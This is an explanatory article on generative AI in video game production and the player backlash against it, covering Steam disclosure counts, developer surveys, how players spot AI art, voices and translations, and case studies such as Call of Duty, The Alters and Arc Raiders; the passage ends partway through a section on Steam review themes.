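# The backlash against generative AI in video games, and why it targets art and writing more than code

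## How generative AI is used in making games

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing works and produces new images, text, sound, video or code on request. Video game developers took it up after 2022, when tools that generate images from written descriptions became available to the public. Many players objected, and since about 2023 public disputes have repeatedly broken out after people discovered that a game's pictures, trailers, voices or writing were made with generative AI. AI-written code has drawn much less anger, even though more game professionals use AI to help with code than to make art.

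All of these tools are trained on existing examples. The maker of an image generator feeds it huge numbers of captioned pictures, and the software adjusts itself until it can turn a new caption into a plausible new picture. A language model learns from text in a similar way, and since code is also text, one model can write a character's lines, translate them and write the program that displays them. Voice models learn from recorded speech and can imitate a particular performer. Many of players' objections arise because the output draws on other people's work and the person typing the request needs no skill at drawing, acting or programming.

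### Where it enters production

Developers build a game from assets, which are pieces of content such as pictures, 3D models, sounds and lines of dialogue. The best public evidence of which assets developers generate with AI is on Steam, the largest store for PC games. Since January 2024, Steam's owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's store page.

Visual work usually begins with concept art, the early pictures that guide a game's look and do not normally ship with it. An art director can type a description into an AI image generator, get dozens of variations within minutes and give the useful ones to an artist as a starting point. Later, the team can also use AI to quickly make placeholders, temporary assets that stand in for unfinished art. The team means to replace these before release, but players will see any that it forgets to replace.

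The most common disclosed use of generative AI is to make finished images, such as wall textures, character portraits, icons and background posters. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026), published on the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, reports a Reddit user's tally in which 63% of the Steam games that disclose AI mention art. The amount of AI art varies widely between games. Tom's Hardware described a game with 2.5 million copies sold that has AI-generated paintings inside its main house. The life simulator *inZOI* uses AI to generate textures, according to WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam*.

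Text and translation appear in 30% of disclosures in the same tally, music in 21% and voices in 7%. Machine translation lets a small studio offer languages it could not otherwise pay for, and synthetic speech lets it give every character a voice, as the developers of *Liar's Bar* did. Both uses are more common in popular games. The pseudonymous data analyst fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, read the disclosures of 138 games with at least 1,000 reviews and 400 games with fewer than 50. Voices appeared in 24% of the popular group and 8% of the obscure one, and translation in 18% and 6%. Art was more common in the obscure group, at 72% compared with 57%, and the typical game in that group disclosed little else.

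Trailers, store banners and other marketing account for 26% of disclosures. In 8% of cases the developer used AI only on the store page, so the game itself may contain none.

AI-assisted programming ranges from finishing a single line to writing whole features. Vibe coding is the most extreme form, in which a person describes the result they want to an AI model and reads little or none of the code it writes. Only 16% of disclosures mention code, but that figure is a poor measure of how many developers use AI to program. According to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026), Valve's form covers what players see or hear in a game and leaves out the tools used to develop it.

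A last group, 3% of the games that disclose using generative AI, generates material while the game runs. The program sends the player's words or situation to a model and shows the reply. The developer can set limits on the model but cannot read every line before release, as a writer or editor could with a script. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, a 2026 study by Northeastern University computer scientists Bazzaz and Cooper, quotes a Steam reviewer who enjoyed one such game, in which players make up stories and an AI-driven king mocks the dull ones.

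### Older kinds of automation

Games have generated their own content automatically for more than forty years. In procedural generation, developers write rules, such as how rooms may connect or how far apart treasure should lie, and the program applies them with some randomness to create a new map. *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984) used this method to make large, varied worlds on computers with very little memory. Developers often wanted from it what they now want from generative AI, including lower costs and more content from a small team. Bazzaz and Cooper concede that generative AI is a branch of procedural generation on a broad definition, but developers, players and Steam's own labels distinguish the two. The distinction is reasonable because a map generator follows decisions made by the game's designers, whereas an image generator relies on patterns from the work of people who had nothing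 to do with the game. Players also experience procedural generation by playing, for example when a dungeon's layout changes with each new game, but notice generative AI mostly by looking at an asset or reading a label.

Players did not automatically accept procedural generation. When *No Man's Sky* launched in 2016 with 18 quintillion procedurally generated planets, players complained that the landscapes were repetitive and meaningless, and the technique became known for emptiness. The developers restored the game's reputation through years of further work, and in 2025 it won best ongoing game at The Game Awards for the second time.

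Players have also long used "AI" in a different sense, to mean the programmed behaviour of computer-controlled characters. A guard who investigates a noise and then returns to his post is following instructions that a programmer wrote, which involves no training on other people's art or writing.

Image upscaling is closer to generative AI, since common versions, such as Nvidia's DLSS, use a trained neural network. The game draws each frame at a low resolution, which is faster, and the network fills in detail to produce a higher-resolution image. But the network starts from a frame the game has already drawn from its own assets, and it does not create characters or scenes that an artist would otherwise have made.

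### How many games disclose it

Nobody knows how many games contain AI-made material. Developers disclose their own use of AI, so the true number is probably higher than the number of disclosures. VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use 'are up 800%' this year* (2025) includes the same caution. The counts also don't measure how much AI-made material each game contains, since a game with one AI-made texture gets the same label as one made mostly of generated assets.

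Published estimates of the share of 2025 Steam releases that disclose AI use differ widely, with one about twice the other. Bazzaz and Cooper put the share at 10.3%, up from 5.6% in 2024. They copied a list of 5,970 labelled games by hand from SteamDB, an independent database of the store that forbids automated copying, and compared it with a catalogue of 158,899 entries from Steam's own data service. PC Gamer reported a higher estimate by Ichiro Lambe, a developer and former Valve consultant who runs the site Totally Human. On 13 July 2025, Lambe found disclosures on just under 20% of the games released so far that year, and on 7,818 of the about 114,126 games in the whole catalogue.

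Lambe's figure is better than Bazzaz and Cooper's. It already exceeded their list by nearly 2,000 games, and their own paper mentions more than 10,000 labelled games by February 2026. Their percentages work out at a little over 3,000 games for 2024 and 2025 combined. SteamDB's current statistics show more than twice as many, with 2,215 for 2024 and 4,677 for 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. Some of those labels were added late. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning AI games had added the label after release, often around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rule. Figures for past years therefore rise over time, but late labels cannot explain why Bazzaz and Cooper's list was already missing games in 2025.

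More recent counts agree fairly well with one another. They come from SteamDB, the Reddit tally of about 63,600 releases since January 2024, and *Steam games with AI disclosures*, a page by GaugeDB, another independent database.

| Count | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazzaz and Cooper | Hand-copied list of labelled games | 5.6% | 10.3% | – |
| Lambe, in PC Gamer | Disclosing games as of 13 July 2025 | – | just under 20% (part of year) | – |
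| SteamDB, in GamesRadar+ | All releases, with labels as they now stand | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% (to 1 December) |
| Reddit tally, in 松本 | AI flags in Steam's data | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% (to about the end of October) |
| GaugeDB | Games with a readable store page | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% (year to date) |

GaugeDB leaves out 9,368 games because they are adult-only and need a signed-in account to view, or because their store pages are gone. This may explain why its shares for 2024 and 2025 are the lowest of the three recent counts. If its catalogue otherwise matches SteamDB's, roughly 44% of the missing 2025 games carry a disclosure.

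About a fifth to a quarter of games released in 2025 disclose AI use, as do about two fifths of those released in 2026. The monthly share rose quickly, from 26.4% in October 2025 to 49.9% in October 2026. *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) compares the October 2026 figure with 1.7% in January 2024. In November 2026, 2,790 of 5,253 new games disclosed AI use, or 53%. That summer, fragwyz had projected that the share would pass 50% in 2027 or 2028. The number of releases is growing too, and most of the growth is in games with an AI label. In fragwyz's census of 53,597 games, launches without the label rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month between 2023 and mid-2026, while launches with it rose from about 13 to 530.

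Players who stick to well-known games see the label far less often than these totals suggest. Among 2026 releases in the Reddit tally, 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, compared with 14% of those with 1,000 or more. That is still a significant share, and games with a disclosure include prominent titles such as *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*.

### How many developers use it

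In a January survey by the Game Developers Conference (GDC, 2026), a large annual industry gathering, 36% of more than 2,300 game professionals said they used generative AI tools in their jobs. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. A larger share of all respondents, 52%, knew of the tools being used in their company or department.

Game developers mostly use generative AI for work that players never see. In the survey for GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 36% of respondents said they use the tools. Of those, 81% use them for research or brainstorming, 47% for emails and other daily tasks, 47% for help with code, 35% for prototypes, 20% for marketing material, 19% for asset generation and 5% for features that players interact with directly. About 17% of all respondents therefore use them for code and about 7% to make assets.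 Just over half of the respondents live in the United States. The organisers changed the survey that year and advise against comparing its results with earlier ones, so the results don't show how quickly use has grown.

Steam's AI labels mention art about four times as often as code, while in the GDC survey, using AI for code is more than twice as common as using it for assets. Part of the reason is that Valve's form does not cover tools used behind the scenes. The two sources also cover different people. GDC surveys working professionals, who often work with artists, while most of the labels belong to obscure games, whose makers may have had no artist. As a result, players who read store pages learn a good deal about AI art but very little about AI code.

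### Timeline

- 2022: Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion bring text-to-image generation to the public. The first game on Steam to use generative AI openly appears the same year, by the dating in Gamepressure's *Explosion of games with genAI on Steam*.
- 2023: Valve turns away games with AI art, a policy recalled in Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,000 games using generative AI content are already available on Steam*.
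- January 2024: Valve begins to require AI disclosures.
- April 2024: Lambe finds about 1,000 disclosing games, 1.1% of the catalogue.
- 2025: Disputes break out over *The Alters*, *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, *Anno 117* and *Arc Raiders*; TechSpot names the last three as cases where the outcry over AI assets was loud.
- November 2025: Lambe's count reaches 10,258 games, in the series collected by Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*.
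- January 2026: Valve rewrites the disclosure rule, and GDC publishes its survey.
- October 2026: During Next Fest, Steam's festival of free demos, players ask Valve for a way to filter out games with AI content.
- November 2026: More than half of the month's new Steam games disclose AI. On the 30th Valve cancels the Next Fest planned for February 2027, citing delays from a jump in submissions and making no mention of AI.

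## How players identify AI-made content and how accusations spread

A player can learn from a Steam label that a developer used generative AI, but often not which picture or line of dialogue the AI produced. Many games have no label at all. Players therefore look for evidence themselves, and the best-known disputes began when someone noticed an oddity on screen and posted a picture of it.

### What players look for

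The most familiar sign of an AI-made image is wrong anatomy. Image generators imitate how hands look in their training pictures without keeping track of the number of fingers, and older models often drew too many. Players check faces, limbs and objects for similar mistakes. In a loading image from the strategy game *Anno 117: Pax Romana*, they found blurred, melted faces and strange limbs, according to TechSpot. The publisher, Ubisoft, said that the image had slipped through its review process and that an update would replace it. Such mistakes don't prove that an image is AI-made, because human artists also get hands and perspective wrong.

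A sudden change of style also makes players suspicious, especially if image generators have recently made the new style fashionable. This is weaker evidence than a sixth finger, because artists change styles on purpose and follow fashions too.

Leftover chatbot text is strong evidence of AI use. Chatbots often begin an answer with a sentence addressed to the user, and that sentence ends up in the game if someone pastes in the whole answer. Unless the writers meant it as a joke, it is hard to explain except by someone having used a language model for that passage. It is not evidence that the game's art was AI-generated.

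Players also compare a game with its store page. Bazzaz and Cooper read a sample of 600 Steam reviews that mention AI and found reviewers checking developers' disclosures against the game itself. One developer had disclosed using AI only for reference pictures and inspiration, but a reviewer objected that the game contained hands with three fingers and hands with more than five. Another reviewer looked up a store page in the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and concluded that the developer had not always been open about AI, despite claiming it had. An archived page is good evidence of what a developer disclosed and when, but not of how anyone made a particular image. The sample can't show how many players make these checks, because the researchers deliberately drew 70% of it from negative reviews.

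### *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *7*

In early December 2024, an update to *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, a military shooter published by Activision, added a holiday event. Players who earned 21,000 experience points in it received a new loading screen, according to Dexerto's *Black Ops 6 slammed for alleged use of AI art*. The picture, called "Necroclaus", showed a zombie Santa Claus who seemed to have six fingers on his right hand. 80 Level reported that players also pointed out an odd left hand, unnatural ribbons and a background that looked slightly wrong.

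Some people thought the apparent sixth finger was the kerb of a road behind the hand, according to The Shortcut's *Call of Duty*. Others argued that the six fingers were a reference to the sixth *Black Ops* game, as Push Square (2024) reported when the argument was at its height on the game's official Reddit forum. But players had also found a gloved hand with too many fingers in a picture promoting Gobblegum, an item in the game's zombie mode, and the kerb explanation could not account for that picture.

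Fans then went through the rest of the game's artwork and picked out more loading screens, weapon decals and calling cards, the decorative banners that players attach to their profiles. TechSpot pointed to the odd hair and buckles of a woman on a card named "Hard Breakup". Activision neither confirmed nor denied the accusations, but it eventually added a disclosure to the game's Steam page: "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets." By then players had been speculating for months, according to Windows Central's *Activision is forced to confirm the use of AI*. The disclosure confirmed that the game contained AI-assisted material but did not identify any of it. AI probably drew the Santa, but neither Activision nor its studios have ever confirmed how they made a specific image. PCGamesN's *Activision confirms Black Ops 7 uses gen-AI tools for assets* noted this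 lack of confirmation a year later.

Before *Black Ops 7* came out, its developers tried to reassure players. Miles Leslie, a creative director at the studio Treyarch, said that AI-generated content had appeared in earlier games "by accident", according to Game Infinitus. Briefly's *Black Ops 7 Developers Used AI Tools* reports a further assurance, from August 2025, that the team used generative AI but would put none of the output in the game. The game's Steam page nevertheless carried the same sentence about in-game assets as its predecessor's.

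The second dispute moved much faster. On 13 November 2025, the day before the official release, an X user called Kume posted that almost every calling card in the campaign and endgame looked AI-generated. Insider Gaming credits Kume with sharing the cards first. Several, including "Peekaboo" and "Reeled In", resembled the animated films of Japan's Studio Ghibli. Imitations of that style had spread widely on social media in March 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's image generator.

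By the next day, players were arguing about the cards on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and gaming sites were quoting their posts, as PC Gamer's *Call of Duty* did on launch day. Push Square (2025) reported other cards that seemed to show six-fingered hands, and suspicions that someone had used AI to alter the Prestige emblems, which players prize as signs of long play. Some buyers listed the complaint in their Steam reviews beside faults such as a campaign they could not pause, according to Wccftech's *Call of Duty*. But VGC's *It honestly sucks* found that some players now accepted AI as an inevitable part of games.

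Activision replied the same day, and *Call of Duty Fans Upset About Black Ops 7 Calling Cards* (Taha, 2025) reported the statement that afternoon. The company said it used "a variety of digital tools, including AI tools" and that talented people in its studios still led the creative work. PC Gamer pressed the company on whether AI had made these particular cards and got no answer.

The Ghibli style alone would be poor evidence that AI tools made the cards. TheSixthAxis' *Activision doesn’t deny Black Ops 7 “AI Slop” accusations* notes that *Black Ops 3* (2015), released long before such tools existed, already mixed steampunk cartoons with imitations of Conan the Barbarian and the comic *Watchmen*. The case against the newer cards is stronger because Activision had disclosed using AI for in-game assets and players also found anatomical errors. TheSixthAxis concluded that AI had probably made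 the cards, perhaps with human artists correcting the mistakes.

By August 2026, players were checking even advertisements for signs of AI. On the 18th, the official *Call of Duty* X account posted a picture of a soldier to promote *Modern Warfare 4* at the trade fair Gamescom, and players quickly noticed that the soldier's gun was warped. The company deleted the picture. A representative said that someone had posted it by mistake and that it was a temporary image from a marketing style guide, according to 3DM's *《使命召唤：现代战争4》官方误发内部图！玩家质疑AI生成怒喷* (2026), but did not say whether AI had made it. Some fans doubted the story, and one asked how much AI the team had used if even the style guide contained it. The game's store page disclosed AI use, but six days later ずんこ。 (2026) reported in *『Call of Duty* that players were still disputing individual assets.

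### *The Alters*

The case of *The Alters* began with much better evidence. The Polish developer 11 bit studios released the science-fiction survival game on 13 June 2025, according to Indie-Games.eu's *11 bit studios addresses AI use in The Alters*, and critics liked it. Soon afterwards, the Reddit user EarthlingKira posted a screenshot of a computer display in the game's scenery. The text on the display began, "Sure, here's a revised version focusing purely on scientific and astronomical data."

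EarthlingKira's post, quoted in Stevivor's *The Alters accused of using AI for text-based outputs*, was more a question than an accusation. EarthlingKira mentioned that the Steam page declared no AI use, but suggested that the line might be a joke about a captain too lazy to write his own log. The post attracted little attention for more than a week. Then someone shared the image on Bluesky, and it spread over the last weekend of June, according to Kotaku.

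The joke became an unlikely explanation once players found a similar leftover in the Portuguese subtitles of a film that the game's characters can watch. Lucile Danilov, a specialist in translating games, shared the subtitles on LinkedIn and suggested that someone at the developer or publisher might have used a chatbot to translate missing lines at the last minute. Handong Ryu, who claims to have translated the game into Korean, replied that the same section of the Korean version also looked like unedited machine output. If both versions had the same fault in the same place, the cause was more likely a decision at the studio than carelessness at a translation agency. PC Gamer's *Spitting in the face of your international audience*, which takes its title from Danilov's post, brought the exchange to a wider audience.

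On Monday 30 June, 11 bit studios confirmed both findings in a statement. It said that a graphic designer had used the generated log as placeholder text and that the team had forgotten to replace it. The studio had deliberately used AI to translate the subtitles for a few films by outside producers, which it had added late in development. It wanted the subtitles ready at launch and intended to have its usual agencies redo them later. It put the films at about 10,000 words out of 3.4 million across all languages, or 0.3%. The studio conceded that translating the subtitles with AI had been the wrong choice and that it should have told players.

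An illustrator called aurahack argued on Bluesky that even 0.3% cast doubt on the rest, since players could not know whether the studio had also used AI for drafts, concept art or textures. The proven use had already led some people to accuse the studio of generating a character portrait that was probably human work. PC Gamer's reporter found no compelling evidence for the accusation, because complete renders of the character that did not look AI-made had since come to light.

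An update on 14 July replaced the text on the display and the machine-translated subtitles, according to GamingBolt's *The Alters Patch Fixes Rebellious Behavior, Replaces AI-Generated Text* (2025). The update came a month after the game's release, and for much of that time almost nobody had noticed the Reddit post.

The kind of evidence seems to have affected how the two companies answered. A chatbot's greeting was hard for 11 bit studios to deny, and the studio identified the assets within days of the story spreading. The visual clues in Activision's case were open to dispute, and the company never said whether AI had made any particular image. Disclosure was also risky for both companies. Bazzaz and Cooper describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who did not mention it, and trusted those exposed by a third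 party least. A studio therefore has a reason to keep quiet if it expects nobody to find out.

### How well players can tell

In these cases players had concrete evidence. Without it, they may do little better than guess. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) tested this in *Playing the Imitation Game*, an experiment presented at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. They recruited 154 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays participants in online studies. They received 142 complete responses and excluded two people who had answered implausibly fast, which left 140.

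Each participant played six short levels drawn at random from a pool of 60. Half were from *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, and half were from *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Human designers had made half of the levels for each game, and software had generated the rest. The researchers used only generated levels that could be finished and had no visible flaws, because participants could easily have identified a broken level as AI-made. After each level, participants judged whether a human or an AI had made it and rated the experience from 1 to 5.

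Participants were right in 430 of 812 judgements, or 53%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 56.4%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Confidence did not predict accuracy. People who played games often were surer of their answers, but those who rarely played did better than weekly or daily players. Participants' reasons help explain this, since the same feature could support either answer. One *Mario* level started with an enemy right next to the player. One participant thought it was a human prank, while another was sure that no human would design a level that way.

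The ratings depended much more on what people believed about a level than on who had made it:

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Believed AI-made | Believed human-made | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | 2.92 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Quality of design | 2.70 | 3.57 | 0.72 |
| Frustration | 3.60 | 2.84 | 0.54 |
| Challenge | 3.88 | 3.65 | 0.18 |
| Surprise | 2.65 | 2.62 | 0.02 |

The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the ratings. This simple calculation does not account for each person having rated several levels, but Bazzaz and Cooper's statistical model does. In their model, the odds of a higher fun rating were about 4.7 times as great when a participant believed a human had made the level. Who actually made the level had no significant effect.

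The experiment cannot show that suspicion of AI spoils people's fun, because participants formed their own beliefs about who had made each level. Those who were bored or stuck may have decided afterwards that only a machine could have made such a bad level, and Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge this possibility. *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae, 2024) gives some support to this explanation, using an experiment that did assign the labels. Rae showed people human-written news, travel advice, health information and jokes, and presented each text as the work of a human, a human with AI help, or an AI. Readers who thought AI was involved were less satisfied and thought worse of the creator, but they did not judge the text itself to be any worse. However, Bazzaz and Cooper cite several experiments in which people rated artworks lower when they believed AI had made them.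 The influence probably runs in both directions, so the 0.8-point gap in fun likely overstates the effect of suspicion alone.

The study's results also don't transfer directly to disputes about art. Level layouts lack the visual cues, such as the wrong number of fingers, that people look for in AI images. At least two of the six generators in the study worked by solving constraints on what a valid level looks like, which is closer to procedural generation than to how image generators work. The study is more useful as a warning about confidence, because people readily found reasons for judgements that were no better than chance.

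### False accusations

Some developers have to defend work they made by hand. The maker of *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar*, who works under the name Abandoned Sheep, replaced the game's store page picture because so many people took it for AI art. In an interview for Creative Bloq's *How should game developers respond to AI art accusations?*, the developer feared that someone who liked a video of the game might read the accusations in the comments, assume the game itself was full of AI too, and lose interest.

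The four-person team behind *Axion 1986* said that press outlets had refused to cover the game because they took its two-minute trailer for AI slop, a dismissive term for careless AI-made content. The team said its artists had spent 20 years working for companies such as Sony, Disney and Marvel, but people no longer believed that such a small team could make something that looked good.

These accounts come from the developers themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them because a finished picture contains little reliable evidence of how it was made. Artists therefore try to show their process, and some publish development diaries or short videos of themselves drawing, which also serve as advertising. For *The Alters*, the full renders of the disputed character provided similar evidence, but they appeared after the accusation had spread.

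Other developers try to prevent suspicion. They avoid the sepia-tinted cartoon look common in ChatGPT's images and choose typefaces carefully, because uneven lettering is another familiar sign of AI. Some post their art on Reddit and ask whether it looks generated. A few ask because they paid a freelance artist and now wonder whether the artist used AI. Others ask mainly to attract attention to their game.

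There is no good estimate of how many accusations are false. Journalists write about cases that a studio has confirmed or a developer complains about, and many others are forgotten in comment threads.

### Detection when the errors disappear

Image models now make fewer visible mistakes. PCGamesN observed in November 2025 that errors as glaring as the six-fingered Santa had become harder to find, and that players were judging the *Black Ops 7* cards on their feel and unusual subjects. The warped gun of August 2026 suggests that studios still publish some bad images. But an artist can repair a hand in a few minutes, and a studio that checks its images will publish few obvious errors.

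As AI-made images lose their obvious errors, players will miss more of them. They may also accuse more human artists, because an image's general feel is a much less reliable sign of AI than an extra finger. Creative Bloq's article similarly says that someone who dislikes a picture can now accuse almost any style of looking like AI. It also suggests that people may eventually stop making such accusations because they can no longer tell which images are AI-made, though the *Call of Duty* disputes give little sign of that so far.

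Even as image models improve, people will still forget to delete a chatbot's greeting, translators will still recognise unedited machine output, and archives will still keep old versions of store pages. Investigations may therefore come to depend more on documents and witnesses than on the pictures themselves. Players who guess that an obscure new release contains AI content will often be right, since about half of new Steam games now disclose it, but this does not show whether any particular picture in the game is AI-made.

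Bazzaz and Cooper compare the situation to what economists call a market for lemons. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, so the owners of good cars lose out. Similarly, players who cannot recognise human work may begin to distrust all of it, including work by studios that paid artists to draw everything by hand.

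## What players object to in AI-made images, trailers, voices and writing

Players can spot a developer's use of AI from an extra finger or a chatbot's greeting, and they object to it for different reasons. Some object because the result is bad. Others would object however good it was, because they think the developer should have paid an artist, actor or translator. Disputes about every kind of content mix the two complaints, often within a single comment.

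### Images in games

The disputes over *Black Ops 7* and *Anno 117* began with pictures that looked wrong. For *Crazy Taxi: World Tour*, the publisher Sega's disclosure that it had used generative AI for background assets was enough to draw criticism, according to Digital Citizen's *Kingdom Hearts Collection Art Sparks AI Accusations After Fans Spot Strange Details*. Players tend to look at backgrounds less closely than at characters, so bad drawing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

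Steam reviewers who describe AI images in detail often complain that nobody corrected the images. Bazzaz and Cooper quote one who found formless blobs, spiky extra fingers, and eyes and tattoos that changed from one panel to the next. An image generator makes each picture separately, so such details can change between scenes even if every picture looks fine on its own. This reviewer thought someone should have checked the results, but did not oppose all use of AI.

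Players find such faults harder to forgive when the price is high. Another reviewer was angry that a developer wanted $126 for content full of AI images and stock photographs. But AI art bothered one reviewer even in an incremental game, a genre in which players mostly watch numbers grow. The reviewer was baffled that anyone would use it where players expect so little of the graphics, and would have preferred the developer's own drawings, however unskilled.

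Fans also compare a picture with the rest of its series. When they suspected AI in the promotional art for a *Kingdom Hearts* collection, Digital Citizen argued that their attachment to the series' character designs made careless art look disrespectful. The publisher, Square Enix, had not confirmed using AI.

### Trailers

Players may object to a trailer even when they have no complaint about the game it advertises. On 4 January 2024, Respawn Entertainment released a trailer for a crossover between its shooter *Apex Legends* and the role-playing game *Final Fantasy VII Rebirth*. Dot Esports' *Apex Legends devs under fire for seemingly using AI* reports that three days later, a Reddit user posted screenshots of three pictures from the trailer and circled the parts that looked distorted. The suspect pictures appeared in a few quick shots near the end and showed *Apex* characters in *Final Fantasy*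 costumes. Inverse mentioned belt buckles that seemed to melt, garbled patterns and unnatural hands. Respawn's owner, Electronic Arts, did not immediately answer Inverse's request for comment, and the evidence of AI use remained purely visual.

Players were already annoyed about the prices in the *Apex Legends* crossover with *Final Fantasy 7*. The costumes and other cosmetics could cost as much as $360 in total, according to GamesRadar+'s *Apex Legends' Final Fantasy 7 crossover starts on a sour note*. The prices strengthen the complaint about AI-made images, since a company that charges so much for costumes has little excuse for saving money on the pictures that advertise them.

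Money was even more prominent in the dispute over *Fatal Fury: City of the Wolves*, a fighting game by the Japanese company SNK. On 15 January 2026, SNK released a trailer for the game's second season, and commenters almost immediately accused it of using generative AI. According to PC Gamer's *Fatal Fury fans accuse new City of the Wolves trailer* (2026), a Saudi company that is part of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's foundation effectively acquired SNK in 2022. "All that Saudi money and can't pay someone a couple bucks," one YouTube commenter wrote. Others were disappointed that the trailer overshadowed a strong line-up of six new characters.

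SNK neither confirmed nor denied using AI. PC Gamer's reporter was inclined to believe the accusations because so many people had made them so quickly and confidently. That is a weak reason, because commenters read one another's posts and confident people are often wrong about whether something was made with AI. TechRadar's *SNK faces backlash over heavy-handed generative AI usage in Fatal Fury* relied instead on the pictures, and found nearly all the usual signs of AI in several short scenes. Time Extension's *I Can't Promote A Product That I Don't Support* (2026) reported that some viewers also thought the narrator's voice sounded synthetic.

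Some people objected to SNK's marketing rather than to how the game plays. One volunteer resigned over the trailer after six years as a moderator for SNK, writing that it was "against what I stand for". In *Gen AI Sucks, But That Shouldn't Stop You From Playing Fatal Fury*, a Gfinity Esports critic almost loved the game but complained that the marketing made it hard to recommend without looking like a sellout.

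Time Extension noted that some viewers had seen nothing wrong with the trailer, and argued that this made it more important to call out the use of AI. Someone who only wanted good-looking trailers would have concluded that it was less important, so the argument makes sense only if using AI is objectionable in itself.

### Voices in *Arc Raiders*

The multiplayer shooter *Arc Raiders* came out in October 2025 to rave reviews and became one of the year's most-played games. Many of its spoken lines were synthetic. When players "ping" an item or place to point it out to teammates, their character names it aloud. According to Kotaku (2026), the developer, Embark Studios, made many of these lines with text-to-speech software based on recordings of actors, who had received a licence fee. Minor characters also had synthetic voices.

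Many players objected to the AI voices even though Embark had the actors' consent to copy them. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists* expressed the complaint that professional actors could have played these small parts, as they do in many other games. The head of Nexon, the game's publisher, made matters worse by saying that people should assume every game company was now using AI.

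Embark first defended its use of AI voices by pointing to its size. In October 2025, co-founder Stefan Strandberg said that the team was trying to make a rich world while staying small, and that it used generative AI nowhere else in the game. He compared the mix of recorded and synthetic speech to that in *The Finals*, the studio's earlier shooter. Design director Virgil Watkins later told PCGamesN, in *Arc Raiders has been cutting back its AI voices*, that text-to-speech had let Embark include voiced characters when it lacked the capacity to record them.

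In a video the studio released about a year after launch, audio director Bence Pajor gave a different reason. Every new item and feature needs dialogue because players can ping it, and the design kept changing. He said that recording every possible version was impractical and that the actors "would just go crazy" if they had to read them all, according to GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges “Really Fair Criticism”*. This argument is reasonable for the ping system, which needs a very large number of short phrases that may soon be out of date. It is much weaker for characters who explain missions or tell the story, because they have fewer lines and the acting matters more.

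Embark's later decisions support this distinction. In March 2026 its chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said that the team had re-recorded some lines with actors after launch, without saying how many, and that the game now contained fewer AI lines. "A real professional actor is better than AI; that's just how it is," he said. PCGURU's *„Beleőrülnének a színészek* (2026) reports that Embark began re-recording as much of the mission dialogue as it could with the original actors. The studio kept text-to-speech mostly for pings, and still used it to try out lines before deciding which to record.

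Söderlund told KitGuru that Embark pays actors for all their time in the recording booth and separately for permission to use their voices in text-to-speech. Diana Gardner, who plays the character Celeste, called the arrangement "freeing" in the studio's video, because she could take other jobs without having to cancel them to record a few new lines. She considered her contract fair, but when she heard the result, she wondered whether she could still call the performance her own, despite the hours she had spent recording for it. Her doubts are more telling than her praise, because actors have a reason to be polite in an employer's video.

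Consent and payment therefore addressed only one of the objections. The synthetic lines sounded no better, and actors still didn't get the work of performing them. Re-recording fixed both problems and won over at least one prominent critic. Neil Newbon, an actor in *Baldur's Gate 3*, had called on Embark to bring its actors back once the game was a success. After it did, he said "hats off to them", according to FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs deserve “props” for replacing AI voices* (2026). Kotaku expected the remaining text-to-speech to stay a dealbreaker for some players.

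The studio's tone also changed. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* reported that the developer of *Arc Raiders* had called the backlash against AI in games "sensational". By November, executive producer Aleksander Grøndal conceded in the studio's video that there had been "some really fair criticism", according to PC Gamer's *'There was some really fair criticism'* (2 November). He said he had expected some trouble because players had reacted similarly to *The Finals*.

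A month before that, Embark had begun using full motion capture for Celeste, so that the character's face and movements would follow Gardner's more closely. Embark Studios' *Bringing Celeste to life* (2026) explains that the old facial animation had broken players' immersion and had never conveyed the depth of her performance. Like the new recordings, the change was meant to put more of the actor's work into the game.

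### Dialogue and translation

Players have few ways to recognise AI-written dialogue once an editor has removed the obvious signs of it. This may be why disputes about writing tend to start with a chatbot's greeting left in the text or a bad translation, as with *The Alters*. Lucile Danilov, the translation specialist who drew attention to that game's Portuguese subtitles, considered them an insult to players abroad. People who buy a game in another language often pay the same price as everyone else, and they may be the only ones who see the mistakes.

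The Steam reviewers whom Bazzaz and Cooper studied made similar complaints about translated text. Some errors were so obvious that the reviewers doubted anyone had read the text before release. As with the changing tattoos, they objected both to the errors and to the lack of checking. A studio that can't read the language would have to hire someone to check the translation, which would reduce the saving from using AI.

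Developers can reply that many small games would not be available in the player's language without machine translation. The makers of *The Alters* could not make this argument, because they were already working with translation agencies.

### Themes in 600 Steam reviews

These cases show what the loudest critics said about a few well-known games, but Bazzaz and Cooper looked for patterns across many more. They started with 166,745 English-language Steam reviews of games that disclose using generative AI, and kept only those containing "AI" or a related term, such as "disclosure". They removed duplicates, probable spam, reviews of unusual length, reviews by people who had received the game free from the developer, and reviews that no other user had marked as helpful. They then took the most upvoted review of each game, which left 809, and chose 600 of those.

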